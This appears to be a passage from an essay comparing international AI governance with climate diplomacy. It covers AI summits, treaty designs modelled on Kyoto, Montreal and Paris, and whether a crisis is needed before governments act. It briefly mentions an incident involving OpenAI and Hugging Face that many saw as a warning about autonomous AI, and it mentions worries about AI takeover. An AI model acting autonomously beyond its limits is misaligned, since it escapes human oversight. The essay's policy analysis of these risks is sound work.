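AI has no treaty on the scale of the climate treaties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it lets each government choose how to apply this to private companies, and it exempts national security. Most of the diplomacy on AI has taken place at summits.

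At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. These commitments resemble the Paris Agreement in that participants set their own targets, but the participants are companies rather than countries, and there is no regular review.

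The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, covered a much wider range of subjects, from AI's use of energy and water to tools for less widely spoken languages. The United States and the UK did not sign its declaration. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The next will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The British called their summit the "AI Safety Summit", the French chose "AI Action Summit" and the Indians "AI Impact Summit". The Swiss motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

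This broader agenda suits the accumulative hypothesis, though people who worry mainly about a takeover by superintelligent AI may regret the change of emphasis. In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti listed the threats from AI as arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, a list close to Kasirzadeh's. So far, the broader discussion has produced little that is binding.

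The summits also lack some useful procedural features of the COPs. A COP brings together countries that have ratified a treaty. It has a permanent secretariat, and its members have to report their emissions. Unfinished items go automatically onto the next agenda, as several did after Antalya. The host of each AI summit largely picks the topics, so an earlier promise can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance may provide more continuity. Its first meeting in July 2026 drew people from more than 170 countries, but the Dialogue isn't based on a treaty either.

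Perlo wants governments to start drafting binding commitments on AI now, because the COPs took 21 annual meetings to produce the Paris Agreement. At that pace, the AI summits, which began in 2023, would produce a comparable agreement in 2043. Climate negotiators worked faster on the Kyoto Protocol, which they adopted two years after the first COP, but the United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified it.

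### A few developers and a billion users

AI may be easier to govern than the climate because fewer parties need to agree. *Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts the billions of people who cause emissions with the handful of companies that build frontier models and the "dozen or two" states that matter. However, climate negotiations are also more concentrated than they look, since the G20 countries produce about three-quarters of the world's emissions, and they are not on track to keep their own pledges.

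The United States and China, the two states that matter most for AI, also have strong reasons to refuse a treaty. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at the British think tank Chatham House, argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its leading companies by treaty, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models and training methods. The essay's author warns against assuming that China will always refuse. It resisted binding climate targets for years, and it now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. But selling solar panels is profitable, and holding back AI would not obviously give China or anyone else something to sell.

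The paper also points out that AI companies are pursuing large benefits, such as cures for cancer, which makes restraint harder to argue for. Fossil fuels brought enormous benefits too, but people wanted them for heat and movement, and were happy with a cleaner source once it was cheap enough. With AI, people are often paying for the dangerous ability itself. For example, the ability to run an office without staff makes a system both useful and disruptive.

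Having only a few AI developers helps with only some kinds of harm. If five companies made all the most capable models and agreed not to release any that could help someone build a biological weapon, the agreement might well work, because the companies can test for that ability before release. But if a million firms used a permitted model to do their trainees' work, each decision would be legal and save money, and the developers couldn't tell from a firm's requests whether it had stopped hiring. The number of developers would make no difference to those firms.

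Governments already deal with huge numbers of emitters by collecting fuel taxes from refineries and wholesalers, which raises the price every driver pays. This works because every litre of petrol releases the same amount of CO2. A tax on all AI use, however, would fall equally on a firm that replaces its trainees with a model and a firm that uses the same model to teach them. Developers could attach conditions to particular uses, but these are hard to enforce, especially once people can download a model and run it themselves.

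People also use AI in ways that nobody planned. *AI is moving fast*, an article in The Conversation by three University of Sydney researchers, gives the example of pornographic deepfakes, which Reddit users began making in 2017, about two years before the first attempts to regulate them. In an analysis of more than 95,000 deepfake videos, 98 per cent were pornographic. The researchers argue that laws based on a product's intended use miss harms of this kind. They recommend climate governance as a partial model because it has kept attention on new risks for three decades and given people a place to argue about responsibility. They concede that it has not yet proved able to reduce emissions meaningfully.

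### Choosing a design for slow harm

Kyoto's design is the least suited to accumulative AI harm. It requires a common unit of measurement, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and AI has none. It also requires a sensible baseline, because a badly chosen one lets some members meet their targets without doing anything. Kyoto set most targets relative to 1990 emissions, so Russia and Ukraine, whose emissions had fallen when the Soviet economy collapsed, received surplus allowances known as "hot air".

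The Montreal Protocol's design is better suited to particular products that people can do without. Governments could start with apps that make sexual images of real people, for instance, and add to the list by majority vote as new harms appeared. Advanced chips are another promising target for trade rules, since only a few companies can make them. But a trade ban puts pressure only on countries that need something from the members. If the United States stayed outside, the members would mainly cut themselves off from American chips and models.

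A treaty like the Paris Agreement seems the most realistic option for job losses or declining trust. Those harms depend heavily on national schools, labour laws and media, so a single worldwide limit would make little sense. Countries could instead each pledge their own measures and report on the same indicators every five years.

Weak enforcement would also do less harm here than it does in climate policy. A country that suffers 2 per cent of the world's climate damage pays the full cost of cutting its emissions but receives only about 2 per cent of the benefit, so it is tempted to leave the work to others. A country that retrains its workers, or makes sure its hospitals can run without AI, keeps most of the benefit. But voluntary pledges won't be enough to overcome the competitive pressure that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, because no government will want to stop handing decisions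 to AI before its rivals do.

### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on much until something goes badly wrong, because lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to conventions on nuclear safety that the Cold War had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. Such a shock, which political scientists call a focusing event, concentrates harm and attention so strongly that opponents temporarily cannot block a response. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare for a crisis by drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, and giving AI safety institutes authority to act in an emergency.

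*Notes from the other existential risk* reports that people in the climate movement also hoped disasters would prompt action, and were disappointed. Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Pakistan's floods in 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026 brought no change in proportion to the problem. The essay draws on the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old ones. It argues that AI governance has plenty of ideas but no broad movement. Many people saw a recent incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as a warning about autonomous AI, but some commentators played it down as a test with the safeguards switched off, and news coverage turned to other subjects.

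The two positions are mostly compatible, since a crisis could be necessary without being sufficient. Wilkinson and colleagues write that not every crisis changes governance, and one of their three case studies, COVID-19, is a failure. The pandemic caused more than 7 million officially recorded deaths, yet countries largely acted separately. Another of the case studies is the WannaCry attack of 2017, which infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It led to reforms in Britain but very little internationally, because no institution had the authority to act.

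They think the response to the financial crisis was stronger partly because all the major economies suffered at once and everyone could see how the damage spread. Pakistan's floods met neither condition. They struck a country that produces less than 1 per cent of the world's emissions, and scientists could only estimate how much climate change had added to the rain. A few months later, governments agreed to create a fund for loss and damage, but it pays for harm without preventing it. Sandy is harder to explain this way, because it flooded New York, and the United States has great influence over the world's emissions.

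It is less certain that governments need a crisis to reach agreement. All three case studies are of crises, so they can't show how often governments agree without one. The Montreal Protocol is the best counterexample. British scientists announced in 1985 that they had measured an alarming hole in the ozone layer, and governments signed the treaty two years later, before researchers had confirmed that CFCs were causing the hole and before anyone could identify people it had harmed.

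### Why slow harm may give no warning

Accumulating harm from AI could easily lack a focusing event because it is spread across many places and years. If a bank collapses after a false rumour, investigators will look for whoever started it and are less likely to blame the ten years in which customers stopped trusting official denials. Repeated small failures may also make people harder to alarm, and a society that no longer agrees on basic facts will struggle to agree on what a crisis means. Wilkinson and colleagues note that trust in governments, media and science has already fallen across democracies over the past two decades.

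There is a worse possibility, which a simple calculation illustrates. Suppose that only a shock of severity 50 or more would persuade governments to sign a treaty, and that society can currently recover from anything below 100. If accumulated harm lowers that limit by 2 points a year, it reaches 50 after 25 years. From then on, any shock large enough to persuade governments is also too large to recover from. If shocks of 50 or more have a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year, the chance of getting at least one within those 25 years is

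1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40 per cent,

and some of those would already be too severe to serve as a warning. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever resilience falls faster than governments become willing to act.

Regular reviews are one way to strengthen a treaty without waiting for a disaster. The Montreal Protocol requires its members to reassess their controls at least every four years, and members tightened those controls repeatedly as the science improved. An AI treaty could tie similar reviews to indicators of how well societies recover from smaller shocks. Governments would still have to sign the first version without the pressure of a crisis.
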